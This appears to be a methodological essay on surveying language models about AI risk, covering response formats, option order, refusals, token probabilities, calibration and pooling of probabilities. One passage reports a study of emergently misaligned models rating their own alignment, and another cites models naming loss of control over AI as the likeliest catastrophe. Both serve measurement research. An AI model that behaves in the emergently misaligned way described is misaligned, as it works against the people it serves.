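| A prediction of experts' answers | AI Impacts put this question to AI researchers in 2023. Which option did the largest group choose? | The survey result ("harder", 36%) |
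| An answer in a role | Answer as a professor of machine learning who has never worked on AI safety. How hard is the alignment problem? | Answers from people who fit the description |

"Own view" means the answer a model gives when the prompt assigns no role and doesn't mention anyone else's opinion. The term doesn't imply that the model has beliefs.

A model asked for its own view can give something closer to a prediction of what people think. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Julian Kauk asked each model for its own estimate and a short explanation. The models referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources in 18% of the explanations, so some may have been repeating what they had learned about human opinion. A researcher can check for this by asking a model for its own view and for its prediction of experts' views in separate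 conversations. If the model's own view follows its prediction on every topic, it adds little to the experts' answers.

Assigning a model a role can greatly change its answers, even on questions of fact. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) asked which of two clothing businesses was more likely to succeed, from the viewpoint of an investor, a founder or an environmental activist. The probability of choosing a given business differed by 69 percentage points between the investor and the activist, and by 85 points between the founder and the activist. Telling a model to answer "as an AI safety researcher" could change a survey's results just as much.

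Some prompts go further and dictate the answer. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), a paper on changing a model's behaviour through its internal activations, does this in its AI-risk items. One prompt tells the model to respond as someone who does not believe AI poses an existential risk, and always to answer "Yes" to statements that support this position. A model that complies shows that it can recognise what a sceptic would say, but its answers don't show how it would respond without the instruction.

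Most published tests assign the model a role, usually a nationality, age group or political outlook, and compare its answers with those of real people. Their accuracy figures measure how well the model imitates that group, so they don't apply to questions about its own view. Problems with how the model selects an option, such as a preference for the last one, are more likely to affect those questions too.

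### Reading the choice

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. It gives each possible next token t a score z, and the scores determine the probabilities:

p(t) = exp(z_t / T) / Σ exp(z_u / T),

where the sum covers every token u in the vocabulary. The temperature T controls how much chance enters the choice. At low temperatures the most likely token almost always wins, and at a temperature of zero the software simply picks it.

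Suppose a model has a 55% chance of answering "harder" and a 45% chance of answering "as hard". A researcher who collects one answer can't tell that the other was almost as likely. Of twenty answers collected at a temperature of 1, about eleven would be "harder", and the estimated share would have a standard error of 11 percentage points. At a temperature of zero, all twenty would normally be "harder", so the researcher could mistake a nearly even split for a firm opinion.

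Some software reports token probabilities, so a researcher could in principle read the 55% from a single reply, but the probability can vary when the same question is repeated. When Camuffo and colleagues sent GPT-4o the same business question 100 times, the probability of its choosing the first business ranged from 68% to 92%. The range was just as wide at a temperature of zero, which they attribute to hardware and rounding in the calculations.

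Token probabilities can also fail to match what the model writes. Researchers usually look at the first token of the reply, but a model may begin with "My answer is" or "I don't think". Suppose the first token is "A" with a probability of 4%, "B" with 2%, and the start of a sentence with the remaining 94%. A researcher who discards that 94% and rescales the rest will report a 67% preference for A, although most of the full replies might end in B or in a refusal. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding by Wang and colleagues that the most probable first token often doesn't match the model's open-ended answer.

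"Much easier" and "much harder" both begin with "much", so the first token can't distinguish the two ends of the difficulty scale. Lettering the options from A to E solves this, but some models favour particular letters. If a model reasons before answering, the probabilities after the reasoning depend on the argument it wrote, and another run might produce a different argument and a different answer.

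The alternative is to use only the written answer. Software can restrict the reply to the listed options, or the model can answer freely and a person or another model can then match the text to an option. Matching requires judgement, because one person or model might classify a reply that alignment is "difficult but tractable" as "as hard" and another might classify it as "harder".

Ahnert and colleagues compared eight of these methods in 32 million simulated answers from ten models. The models played individual Americans and Germans in surveys on politics. To test stability, they presented the options with and without letters or other labels, in both the original and the reverse order. This table gives the agreement between those versions, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

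| How the researchers read the choice | Models with 1–3 billion parameters | 7–8 billion | 32–70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-token probabilities | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| First token, restricted to the options | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.53 |
| Written answer, restricted to the options | 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Free text, coded afterwards | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.76 |

Written answers from the larger models were much more stable than any answers based on token probabilities. They also matched real people's answers better, so Ahnert and colleagues advise against using token probabilities for simulated surveys. They suggest that token probabilities match human opinion poorly because developers train these models to complete written tasks. The result on matching people applies only to role-playing, but the instability is a reason for caution with any request, since an answer that changes when "D" replaces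 "harder" as an option is a poor measure of the model's view.

A token probability measures how likely the model is to write an answer, not how likely it thinks a claim is to be true. An 80% chance of writing "Yes" to "Will AI cause human extinction?" is like a survey result in which 80% of people answer "yes". A model that puts the risk at 51% and one that puts it at 99% could both write "Yes" every time.

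### One proposition in three formats

Camuffo and colleagues also tested the response format directly. They gave three OpenAI models descriptions of two clothing businesses, one selling eco-friendly children's clothes by subscription and the other selling sustainable clothing to environmentally conscious millennials. Each model judged the proposition that the first business model is better than the second. It did this 20 times in each of three formats: yes or no, a five-point Likert scale, and a number from 0 to 100.

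GPT-4o-mini answered "No" almost every time in the yes-or-no format but leaned towards "Yes" on the Likert and 0–100 scales. Another model, o4-mini, was fairly consistent. When the researchers converted the Likert and numerical answers to "Yes" or "No" using thresholds they had set in advance, agreement between the formats was low.

The measure they used for agreement, Cohen's kappa, exaggerates the problem for a model that always gives the same answer. It is

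κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose a model answers "No" every time in one format and 90% of the time in another. The observed agreement and the agreement expected by chance are both 90%, so kappa is zero. The change of direction in GPT-4o-mini's answers is therefore better evidence of a format effect than the low kappa.

Part of the effect could arise because a model that considers the two businesses equally good should answer "No" when asked if the first is *better*, then choose the middle of the Likert scale and a number near 50. A tie can't explain answers on those scales that lean towards "Yes". The model may tend to write "No" in short replies, or to agree when the format allows partial agreement. Asking whether the second business is better would help tell these explanations apart, since a model that also answers "No" to that question is either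 treating the businesses as equal or answering "No" out of habit.

In a separate test, the researchers swapped the order of the two descriptions. Of the three models, GPT-4o-mini changed its answers the least, even though they had clearly conflicted across formats. Passing a test for order effects therefore does not rule out format effects.

The experiment used a single business proposition, and the 20 answers in each format came from one model, so they are not comparable to answers from 20 independent respondents. It shows that the format can reverse a model's apparent opinion, but not how often this happens. The prompt also contained the descriptions the model had to judge, whereas a model answering a question on alignment would draw on its training data. Published answers in that data might make the model more consistent across formats, but training it to stay neutral on disputed subjects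 might make it less consistent.

*Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber, 2026) used more questions and also found reversals. It tested three small models on questions about gender in multiple-choice, Likert-scale and open formats. In one story, a girl finds her maths class too easy and a boy fears failing because maths is too hard. When asked who is bad at maths, the model Gemma chose "undetermined" from a list but wrote "The boy" when it had no list. On a five-point scale, it strongly disagreed that the boy is bad at maths.

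Across the questions with stories of this kind, Mistral showed the most gender bias of the three models in multiple choice and the least in free text. The prompts assigned no role, so this study comes closer than most to asking for the model's own view. Merzlyakova and colleagues acknowledge that their Likert version also changed the task, because a model could agree with two statements that it would have had to choose between in a list. Some of the reversals may come from this change.

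### Option order and scale length

Reversing the order of the options should not change the answer of a respondent with a settled opinion. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) gave Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, 193 questions from the World Values Survey and reversed the options in half of the runs. The model favoured options near the end of the list, and its average answer, converted to a scale from 0 to 1, differed by about 0.20 between the two orders.

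On a five-point scale, a shift of 0.20 is 0.8 of a step. If the options for alignment difficulty are numbered 1 to 5, the model's average might be 3.4 in one order and 2.6 in the other. The first average would suggest that the model rates alignment as harder than other problems, and the second would suggest that it rates alignment as easier.

Phi-3-mini was answering in the role of groups such as Germans, women or conservatives. Williams and colleagues found order effects of similar size in versions of the model that other researchers had trained on each group's writing, so they attribute the effects to the underlying model rather than the role-playing. If so, the same preference for later options probably also affects Phi-3-mini's answers when it isn't playing a role. The preference may be weaker in larger models, whose written answers were more stable in Ahnert and colleagues' comparison.

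Williams and colleagues dealt with the effect of option order by combining equal numbers of answers from both orders. This balances the average, but it can make a meaningless pattern look like an opinion. If a model always picks the last option, half the combined answers will be "much easier" and half "much harder", with an average in the middle. A reader might conclude that the model alternates between two extreme opinions. Reporting each order separately would show that its answers depended only on the options' positions.

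The number of options also affects the results. Merzlyakova and colleagues tried scales with two, four, five, nine and ten points, and the two-point scales gave substantially different results from all the others. Scale length made more difference than whether 1 stood for agreement or disagreement. The two-point result is a reason to avoid yes-or-no questions when a model's view could be a matter of degree, but it doesn't show that more options are always better.

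When a story didn't contain the answer, the models chose the neutral part of the scale less often as scales got longer. Some of this drop is expected by chance, because a model answering at random would pick the midpoint 20% of the time on a five-point scale and only 11% on a nine-point scale.

The models also chose the midpoint less often than people tend to. Even when a story gave no basis for an answer, they often picked a side, and strong answers in opposite directions cancelled out in the average. As with human respondents, the share of answers for each option is more informative than the mean.

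### Refusals and neutral answers

Language models often decline to take sides on contested questions, and the difficulty of alignment is one. A model may write that experts disagree, or that as an AI it has no opinion. Merzlyakova and colleagues found that models avoided a definite answer more often in free text than in multiple choice. Their "unknown" category combined several kinds of reply, including refusals, non-committal answers and correct observations that the story didn't contain the answer. A survey on alignment should separate at least these four:

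- a refusal to answer
- a statement that nobody knows
- a substantive middle answer, such as "as hard as other problems"
- a reply that fails to follow the format

In the survey by Williams and colleagues, 5–6% of Phi-3-mini's role-played answers matched none of the options. The rate was above 10% on questions with numerical options, which suggests that small models may have particular trouble with numbered scales.

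Researchers often leave out replies that don't answer the question. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026), a study of how closely models match European values, let models answer freely and then assigned the text to Likert options. It compared the models only on questions that all of them had answered, which removed eight questions, most of them on controversial topics or specific institutions. Four of the eight were also among the questions that human respondents had most often left unanswered. In a survey about AI, the same rule could remove the questions on extinction while keeping those on software.

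Suppose a researcher asks a model the difficulty question 100 times. The model chooses "harder" 30 times and "as hard" 10 times, and refuses 60 times. "Harder" makes up 75% of the replies if the researcher drops the refusals, and 30% if the researcher counts them. If the researcher had made the model choose every time, the share of "harder" could have been between 30% and 90%.

Forcing a model to choose produces a complete set of answers but can change them. Paul Röttger and colleagues, cited by Ahnert and colleagues, found that instructions such as telling a model to take a clear stance altered which option it chose. A survey can measure this effect by offering "cannot judge" in half of the runs. In the example, suppose the model splits its answers 45 to 55 between "harder" and "as hard" when it cannot decline. That is 15 more answers for "harder" and 45 more for "as hard" than in the first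 set of runs, when it could decline. The model then seems to be choosing the middle option instead of declining, so it would be misleading to report that it finds alignment about as hard as other problems.

The position of the opt-out also matters. Merzlyakova and colleagues compared models' answers with Americans' answers to opinion questions that included "Refused" as an option. The match was generally worse when "Refused" came first. A designer who wants to compare models should keep the opt-out in one place, usually at the end, while changing the order of the other options.

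### Tests on AI risk itself

No published test from 2025 or 2026 appears to put the same question about AI risk or alignment to models in several response formats. The closest is Kauk's survey, which used one prompt and one format. Each model had to give a probability and choose the most likely cause of a catastrophe from four options: malicious use, an AI race, organisational failures or loss of control over AI ("rogue AI"). The options appeared in random order in every call.

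The models picked loss of control in 88% of their answers at default settings, and an AI race in 10%. The options were listed in random order, so a preference for one position in the list can't explain the result. The wording could still have favored loss of control, because the question covered the "disempowerment" of humanity as well as extinction, and that word fits a machine takeover better than an engineered pandemic. The result could also reflect partition dependence, where an option's share depends on how the options are divided. A follow-up could split loss of control into two options, such as badly specified goals and deliberate deception, and see whether their combined share stays at 88%.

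Despite the high figure, answers also varied somewhat between runs. Kauk ran each model five times at every reasoning setting it offered, and all five runs named the same cause in only 72% of the combinations of model and setting.

Models rarely refused to answer, even though the subject was human extinction, and 96.7% of the 3,330 calls produced a valid answer. But the prompt required a fixed set of fields and gave no option to decline, so the result shows that models will answer when told to, not that they would volunteer an opinion. The analysis also excluded models that never gave a valid answer.

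Researchers have also asked models to rate their own alignment. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) studies models that behave badly in general after training on a narrow task. The models rated themselves on scales from 0 to 10, for example from "clearly aligned" to "clearly misaligned". The researchers wrote ten paraphrases of each question and ran each one 50 times, which guards well against the effects of any one wording. They excluded replies without a number, such as one saying the model doesn't "have a scale rating".

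All six listed questions put 0 at the good end of the scale. If training made a model more likely to write high numbers for an unrelated reason, its ratings would look like admissions of misalignment. Reversing the scale in half of the runs would test this. The excluded replies could matter too, because if a model refuses to rate itself after one kind of training but not after another, the average doesn't show that change.

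### A procedure for model surveys

Camuffo and colleagues recommend writing three to five paraphrases of a question, running each one twenty times, and using models from at least two developers. They also advise against using models to classify material on which experts disagree for good reasons, because it has no correct label. Experts disagree in this way about how difficult alignment is, so a survey of models can show how the models answer but can't establish which experts are right.

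Paraphrases deserve more of the budget than repeats. In one of their tests, moving a clause to a different place in the sentence changed the results by between 8 and 28 points compared with the other wordings, although the meaning was the same. Suppose that a model's chance of answering "harder" varies between wordings with a standard deviation of 10 points, and that each single answer has a standard deviation of 50 points, as it does when the chance is close to even. With P paraphrases and S runs of each, the standard error in percentage points is about

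√(10²/P + 50²/(P × S)).

| Paraphrases | Runs of each | Total calls | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20 | 80 | 7.5 points |
| 20 | 4 | 80 | 6.0 points |
| 4 | 200 | 800 | 5.3 points |

With four paraphrases, no number of repeats can bring the error below 5 points. Twenty paraphrases give almost the same precision as the last row with a tenth of the calls.

A survey of models on alignment difficulty could proceed as follows:

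1. Choose one request (own view, prediction or role) and use it in every prompt. Start a new conversation for each call, so that earlier answers can't influence later ones.
2. Write at least four paraphrases and have someone else check that they mean the same. Leave out famous names unless they are part of the question. In the business experiment, adding that Peter Thiel or Elon Musk backed one option changed the results by 12 to 13 points compared with an unknown name, and a mention of Stuart Russell might do the same.
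3. Reverse ordered scales in half of the runs. For lists with no natural order, such as causes of a catastrophe, rotate the options so that each appears equally often in every position.
4. Reverse the claim in some of the runs, asking for agreement that alignment is easier than other problems as well as that it is harder, to check for agreement bias.
5. Offer "cannot judge" in half of the runs.
6. Run each version about 20 times at the model's usual temperature. With four paraphrases, two scale directions and two versions of the opt-out, this comes to 320 calls per model, before any with the claim reversed.
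7. Collect written answers and read a sample of the full replies to check that the coding is right.
8. Publish the share of answers for each option, separately for each order and wording, with refusals and invalid replies as their own categories.
9. Record the model's exact version, the date and the reasoning setting. When Camuffo and colleagues had GPT-5 score one business plan against another from 0 to 100, its average rose from 55 to 65 with more reasoning.
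10. Keep a small set of questions unchanged and repeat it whenever the developer updates the model. If the answers to the main survey change between rounds, this set can show whether the new version also answers unrelated questions differently.

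## Asking a language model for a probability or a distribution

A list of options can show which side a model picks, but not how likely it rates a claim. Researchers can get a number in at least five ways. An example claim is that AI vastly better than humans at all professions will exist within two years of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI).

| Method | What the researcher asks for | What the result is |
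|---|---|---|
| Stated probability | A percentage, once | The number the model writes |
| Average of repeated answers | The same percentage, 20 times in new conversations | The number the model typically writes |
| Share of yes answers | "Will this happen?", 20 times | How often the model writes "yes" |
| Stated quantiles | The years by which there is a 10%, 50% and 90% chance | Three points on a curve, from which an analyst estimates the chance for two years |
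| Probabilities over bins | A division of 100% among ranges of years | The probability of the bin "under two years" |

The share of yes answers shouldn't be grouped with the other measures, because a model that states 20% on every run should answer "no" every time, which makes its share 0%.

### Why the spread of repeated answers is not uncertainty

When a model answers 8%, 10% and 12% on three runs, the spread shows only how much its answer changes between runs. Reporting "10%, plus or minus 2" can therefore mislead, because the uncertainty about the event is expressed by the probability itself. A model that gives a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads on each of a hundred runs has no spread, although heads and tails are equally likely.

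*Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (Kamath, Madathil and colleagues, 2026) compares the spread of models' answers with that of people's. It uses 210 short inferences built from an older test of common sense, such as one from "The girl looked pale" to "Her father read her a story". Between 25 and 30 people rated how likely each conclusion was, from 0 to 100. Eight reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, rated each conclusion 30 times.

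The models' answers almost never varied as much as the people's. The people's answers varied more than Gemini 3's on all 210 items. Raising the temperature didn't close the gap, and models often began producing endless random text before they reached human levels of variation. Claude Opus 4.6, which the researchers left out of the main comparison, gave almost the same number on every run.

The spread of a model's answers doesn't measure its uncertainty. If it did, Opus 4.6 would be certain of the exact probability that a father reads to his pale daughter, and a researcher could make a model less certain about the future by changing a software setting. The human spread reflects disagreement among about 28 people who each gave one number, not any one person's uncertainty.

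Kamath and colleagues also found that the models rarely answered in the middle of the scale, even on items where the median person did. This matters more for a survey than the narrow spread does, because it also affects the average answer.

Repeated runs help to establish a model's typical answer, but they do not make that answer more likely to be right. If the model's stated probabilities have a standard deviation of 5 points, the average of 25 runs has a standard error of one point.

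### Round numbers

Models' percentages also depend on whether they can give any number or must choose from a list. In *From Demographics to Survey Anchors*, Garzón, Baron and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-14B, a model small enough to run on local computers, older Europeans' answers to a survey on health and retirement, and had it predict each person's answers to withheld questions. Two of these questions asked for a probability, one of living to a certain age and the other of working full-time after 63. In one version the model could give any number from 0 to 100, and in the other it chose from a list of multiples of ten.

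Open answers gave a smoother distribution than the list, which concentrated answers on a few values. Both formats gave a lower average than the real respondents did, so changing the format didn't remove the bias. Garzón and colleagues give no figures for this comparison, and elsewhere they report that the model overestimated people's chances of survival. The direction of the bias is therefore in doubt, but the difference in shape doesn't depend on it.

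The model was also imitating people, who round their answers, so some of the clustering may have been accurate. A model giving its own view has no such reason to round, but the 10% median in Kauk's survey of 241 models could still partly reflect a tendency to give round figures. Counting how many answers were exactly 10% and how many were 8%, 9%, 11% or 12% would help to show whether it does.

One possible remedy is to tell the model not to round. Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, which tested 38 prompts on four models from 2024, using 100 forecasting questions that resolved in December 2024. One prompt told the models not to "unnecessarily favour round numbers". Their Brier score with this prompt was 0.011 higher (slightly worse) than with a plain control prompt, but the difference wasn't statistically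 significant.

This doesn't show that the warning failed, because the researchers scored accuracy and didn't count round numbers. If the unrounded answers were correct, rounding them to the nearest 10% would worsen the score by only about 0.0008 on average. The standard error of the measured difference was about 0.005, so the study could not have detected the improvement from eliminating rounding. The warning did seem to raise the forecasts, which averaged 47.9% with it and 45.3% without.

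A survey of models can measure rounding directly if the prompt allows decimals and the analyst counts the answers that are multiples of five and ten, with and without the warning.

### Numbers in the prompt

Another of the 38 prompts told models not to let initial values or assumptions influence them. It changed the Brier score by only 0.001, but the control prompt contained no deliberate anchor, so the result doesn't show whether the warning works when there is one. Forecasts were on average 11.9 points from 50% with the warning and 13.4 without, which suggests the warning made them more cautious.

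A third prompt came closer to supplying an anchor. It included sample forecasts of 65%, 40% and 55% for unrelated questions. The models' average forecast was 47.2%, about two points above the control and closer to the samples' average of 53%. But the shift was small, and the samples also contained short arguments that could have affected the answers in other ways.

A proper test needs a number that carries no information. Before the takeoff question, the researcher could ask whether the probability is above or below 3% in half the runs, and above or below 60% in the other half. The researcher should state in the prompt that a computer drew the number at random. Otherwise the model might reasonably treat it as a hint, as it might move towards a figure attributed to experts.

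The size of the effect is

anchoring index = (median after high anchor − median after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor).

If the medians are 26% and 14%, the index is 12/57, or about 0.21. An index of 0 means the anchors had no effect, and an index of 1 means the answers moved as far as the anchors did.

Some prompts accidentally contain anchors. A designer who shows the required format as "Forecast: 10%" has suggested 10% as an answer. Schoenegger and colleagues avoided this by writing "Forecast: X%".

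### Are stated probabilities calibrated?

A model is calibrated if events it rates at 10% happen about 10% of the time, and likewise for every other percentage. The Brier score doesn't measure this on its own, because it also rewards telling likely events from unlikely ones. But calibrated forecasts have a predictable score. When such a forecast is p, the event happens with probability p, and the expected squared error is p(1 − p). For a set of forecasts with mean m and standard deviation s, this averages to

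expected Brier score = m − m² − s².

Applying the formula to two of the prompts gives a rough check:

| Prompt | Mean forecast | Standard deviation | Score if calibrated | Actual score (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.453 | 0.185 | 0.214 | 0.22 |
| Bayesian reasoning | 0.476 | 0.250 | 0.187 | 0.245 |

The actual scores are estimates from the averages that Schoenegger and colleagues published. The control forecasts scored about as well as calibrated forecasts would have, although errors in opposite directions could have cancelled out. The second prompt was an instruction to begin with a prior probability and update it for each new piece of information. It moved the forecasts closer to 0% and 100% but made them less accurate. Answering 50% to every question would have scored almost as well.

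On this evidence, a detailed reasoning procedure can produce false confidence, so it may not improve models' answers in a survey about takeoff. Longer reasoning is not necessarily the cause, since Kamath and colleagues found no significant change in any model's median answer between low and high reasoning effort on 30 of their items.

Training a model to estimate probabilities may work better than prompting a model for them. *Always Tell Me The Odds* (2025) describes models built to estimate the probability of a statement in a given context. The best of them outperformed existing prompting methods on several tasks.

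None of this shows that a model's estimate for takeoff is calibrated. Many of the forecasting questions were about whether a price or a temperature would rise within a week, where an answer near 50% is often sensible. A model can be calibrated on those questions and still be badly wrong about unprecedented events.

### How often stated intervals contain the truth

Models do much worse when they have to state a range. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, tested three small commercial models on 500 questions that call for a rough order of magnitude, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania (about 10¹³). The models gave intervals that were supposed to contain the answer with a stated probability. On average, their 99% intervals contained it only about 65% of the time. These are the results for GPT-4o-mini:

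| Confidence requested | Answers inside the stated interval | Answers inside an interval built from token probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 85% |
| 95% | 59% | 89% |
| 99% | 64% | 90% |

Asking for a higher confidence level barely changed how often the stated intervals contained the correct answer. Some answers in the key are estimates, and errors in them may explain a few misses, but they can't explain why the hit rate barely changed between the 90% and 99% confidence levels.

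For the last column, the researchers had the model answer with a single whole number, the power of ten. They read the probabilities of the possible first tokens and collected the most likely numbers until their probabilities added up to the requested confidence. This worked much better than asking for an interval, even though token probabilities had been unstable in simulated opinion surveys. It may have helped that each possible answer was a short number with a clear meaning. The method requires access to enough token probabilities, which only GPT-4o-mini offered among the three models.

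Epstein and colleagues suggest that on each run a model uses only part of its full distribution. If that part holds a share β of the probability, an interval with stated confidence c should contain the truth with probability β × c. With β = 0.65, that gives about 59% for a 90% interval and 64% for a 99% interval, which fits the nearly flat results.

The theory also implies that an analyst can correct a 90% interval by collecting the limits from many runs, then taking the 5% quantile of the lower limits and the 95% quantile of the upper limits. To see why this works for the lower limit, let a be the share that should lie below it, here 5%. If a slice of width β starts at a uniformly random position between 0 and 1 − β, the lower limit is at that position plus βa. Across many runs, the a-quantile of the starting position is (1 − β)a, and adding βa gives exactly a.

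In that case, variation between runs would help reveal the model's uncertainty about a quantity, though the spread of repeated best guesses still would not. The researchers report that quantile adjustments reduced overconfidence, but the slice is an assumption, and nobody has observed it inside a model.

A safer correction, called conformal prediction, uses other questions with known answers. The analyst measures how far each true answer falls outside the model's interval, finds the distance that would have been enough for 99% of the questions, and extends both ends of every new interval by that distance. This brought the models' coverage close to the requested levels, but it works only when the new questions resemble the old ones. There are no past takeoffs to compare with, so a researcher can conclude only that a model's takeoff interval is probably too narrow.

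### Whole distributions

On some subjects, models' intervals aren't too narrow. In *OpenEstimate*, Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) had models give full distributions for 178 statistics about salaries, company finance and health, such as the average weight of American adults who have diabetes and a certain level of mercury in their blood. The researchers combined such conditions at random so that the models were unlikely to have read the answers.

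Researchers compared each model with a simple estimate from five data points. The best guess of OpenAI's o4-mini was closer to the truth than this estimate for 74% of the health statistics, 51% of the finance statistics and 37% of the salary statistics. The models' distributions were generally too narrow for finance and health but too wide for salaries, so widening them all by the same factor would have made the salary results worse. A wide distribution reliably indicated a poor estimate only for the health statistics.

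Renda and colleagues asked GPT-4o and o4-mini for distributions in two formats. In one, the model chose a family of distributions and gave its parameters. In the other, it gave the values at the 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles. They found no consequential difference in performance between the two.

Quantiles are still the better choice for a survey because mistakes are easier to spot. The parameter μ of a lognormal distribution is on a logarithmic scale, and the prompt had to include a warning about this. If a model writes μ = 30 for a median of $30, the actual median is e³⁰, or about 10 trillion dollars. A reader would notice this error immediately if the model had stated the median directly.

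This method needs two changes before anyone uses it for takeoff. The model, like human respondents, should first state the probability that vastly better AI never arrives. The designer should also vary or remove the worked numerical examples in the quantile prompt, such as summer temperatures between 22 and 30 °C, because they could affect how wide a range the model gives.

If the survey uses bins instead, a researcher can test for partition dependence the same way as with people, by giving each half of the runs a different set of bins.

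### Very small probabilities and "1 in X"

A 90% interval should leave 5% of the probability on each side, and a 99.8% interval only 0.1%, but the models' intervals contained the truth about equally often at both levels. Epstein and colleagues take this as a sign that models have trouble distinguishing rare events with different probabilities. If they are right, the difference may not be meaningful when a model gives 0.1% for one extinction risk and 1% for another.

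College graduates gave far lower probabilities of extinction when answering as "1 in X" than as percentages, and models might do the same. Two of the forecasting prompts changed the format in a similar way, but neither establishes whether models do. One had the models state odds, think of two or three related statements, give new odds assuming each was true, and then convert the result into a percentage. The Brier score was significantly worse than with the control, by 0.023, but the extra steps may have caused the difference. The other prompt asked in how many of 100 similar cases the event would occur. It improved the Brier score by 0.014, the most of the first 37 prompts, though this was significant only in the simpler of two analyses. Whole-number answers out of 100 also can't express probabilities between 0% and 1%.

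A direct test could use rare events whose frequency is known:

1. Take about 60 events from national birth and death records, with frequencies from 1 in 50 to 1 in 100,000. Combine conditions at random, such as age, month and region, so that the model can't simply recall the figure.
2. Ask for each frequency in three formats: the percentage of cases in which the event happens, the percentage in which it doesn't, and "1 in X". Allow at least five decimal places in the percentages. The second format tests answers above 99%.
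3. Convert every answer into a probability that the event happens, and calculate log₁₀(answer / true frequency). An answer of 1% for a 1 in 10,000 event has an error of +2, meaning a hundredfold overestimate.
4. Ask about extinction from AI in the same three formats.

Because the frequencies are known, this measure is sensitive to errors at the bottom of the scale, unlike the Brier score. Suppose that percentages are ten times too high on the known events, while "1 in X" answers are usually within a factor of three. If the two formats also differ tenfold on extinction, that is some reason to prefer the "1 in X" answer. It would be weaker evidence than an outcome, since a model may handle birth records and human extinction differently.

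### Checking coherence without an outcome

Some errors in a model's probabilities show up even when nobody knows the right answer. The probabilities of a claim and its denial must add up to 100%, a narrower event can't be more likely than a wider one that includes it, and the probability that something happens by a deadline can't fall as the deadline moves later.

Here is an example with invented answers. A researcher asks a model each question 20 times in separate conversations and averages the results.

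| Claim | Average answer (invented) |
|---|---|
| A. Vastly better AI exists within 2 years of HLMI | 15% |
| B. Vastly better AI does not exist within 2 years of HLMI | 75% |
| C. It exists within 2 years and AI systems did most of the research that led to it | 20% |
| D. It exists within 10 years | 45% |
| E. It exists within 30 years | 40% |

The answers to A and B, 15% and 75%, add up to 90%. They should add up to 100%, because exactly one of the two outcomes must happen. If the answers were prices for bets that pay £1, someone could buy both bets for 90p and be certain to receive £1. The answers also imply different probabilities of a fast takeoff, 15% from A and 25% from B, so the wording has produced a gap of 10 points.

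C describes a special case of A, so its probability should be no higher than 15%. AI researchers showed the same pattern when they gave extinction through loss of control a higher probability than extinction from AI in general. A model might also misread C as the conditional probability of a fast takeoff if AI systems do most of the research. That probability could correctly be higher than A's, so the researcher should read some of the full replies before calling this an error.

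The model's probability for E is lower than its probability for D, which is inconsistent because anything that exists within 10 years also exists within 30. This check can also include answers in other formats. If the same model gives 8 years as its 50% date, that implies a probability of at least 50% for D, which conflicts with the 45% it stated.

Some of these differences could be due to chance. Suppose that individual answers have a standard deviation of 10 points. Each average then has a standard error of 2.2 points, and the sum or difference of two averages has a standard error of 3.2 points. The 10-point shortfall in A and B is more than three standard errors, but the 5-point gaps between C and A and between D and E are only about 1.6. The researcher would need 32 runs of each question for a 5-point gap to equal two standard errors.

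Checking whether the probabilities of an event and its complement sum to 100% can miss large inconsistencies when those probabilities are near 0% and 100%. If a model puts extinction at 0.1% and survival at 99%, the total is 99.1%, but the second answer implies a 1% chance of extinction, ten times the first. For rare events, a better test is to convert both answers into the probability of the rare event and compare them as a ratio.

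A model that answers 50% to every claim also passes all three checks on the five questions above, so passing doesn't show any knowledge of the subject. Passing is even weaker evidence when the questions are in one conversation, because the model can subtract its earlier answer of 15% for A from 100 to answer B. Separate conversations test the format better. Afterwards, the researcher can give the model all its averages in a new conversation, ask it to correct any contradictions, and publish the answers from before and after.

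## Pooling answers and comparing experts with models

Pooling combines many respondents' answers into one number or distribution. The pooling rule can change the result as much as the response format does, and it can hide or magnify a format effect. An analyst therefore has to choose the rule before comparing experts with each other or with a language model.

### Three ways to pool percentages

Suppose five researchers put the chance of human extinction from AI at 0.01%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 90%. The mean of their answers is 23.2%, the median is 5%, and the geometric mean of odds gives a probability of 4.0%. To calculate the last figure, the analyst converts each answer to log-odds (−9.21, −4.60, −2.94, −1.39 and 2.20), averages them to get −3.19, and converts that back to a probability.

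| Change to the five answers | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.2% | 5% | 4.0% |
| The lowest becomes 1 in 10 million | 23.2% | 5% | 1.0% |
| The highest becomes 99% | 25.0% | 5% | 6.2% |
| The middle one becomes 2% | 22.6% | 2% | 3.3% |

The essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends the mean. A reader who believes that one of the five researchers is right, but has no idea which, should give each answer a weight of one fifth, which produces the mean. The mean also limits the damage from a careless answer, because one respondent among a thousand can move it by at most 0.1 percentage points, while one extreme answer can move the average log-odds by any amount.

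The essay's other main argument is that probabilities of outcomes that exclude each other should add up. Here is its example, applied to the length of takeoff:

| | Under 1 year | 1–10 years | Over 10 years | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 50% | 25% | 25% | 100% |
| Expert 2 | 25% | 50% | 25% | 100% |
| Expert 3 | 25% | 25% | 50% | 100% |
| Mean | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 100% |
| Median | 25% | 25% | 25% | 75% |
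| Geometric mean of odds | 32.5% | 32.5% | 32.5% | 97.5% |

An analyst can rescale the last row to 100%, but doing so raises the pooled chance of a takeoff under one year from 32.5% to 33.3% only because the survey also asked about the other outcomes. For this reason, Murphy and colleagues report means for the LEAP panel's scenario question, although they use medians elsewhere.

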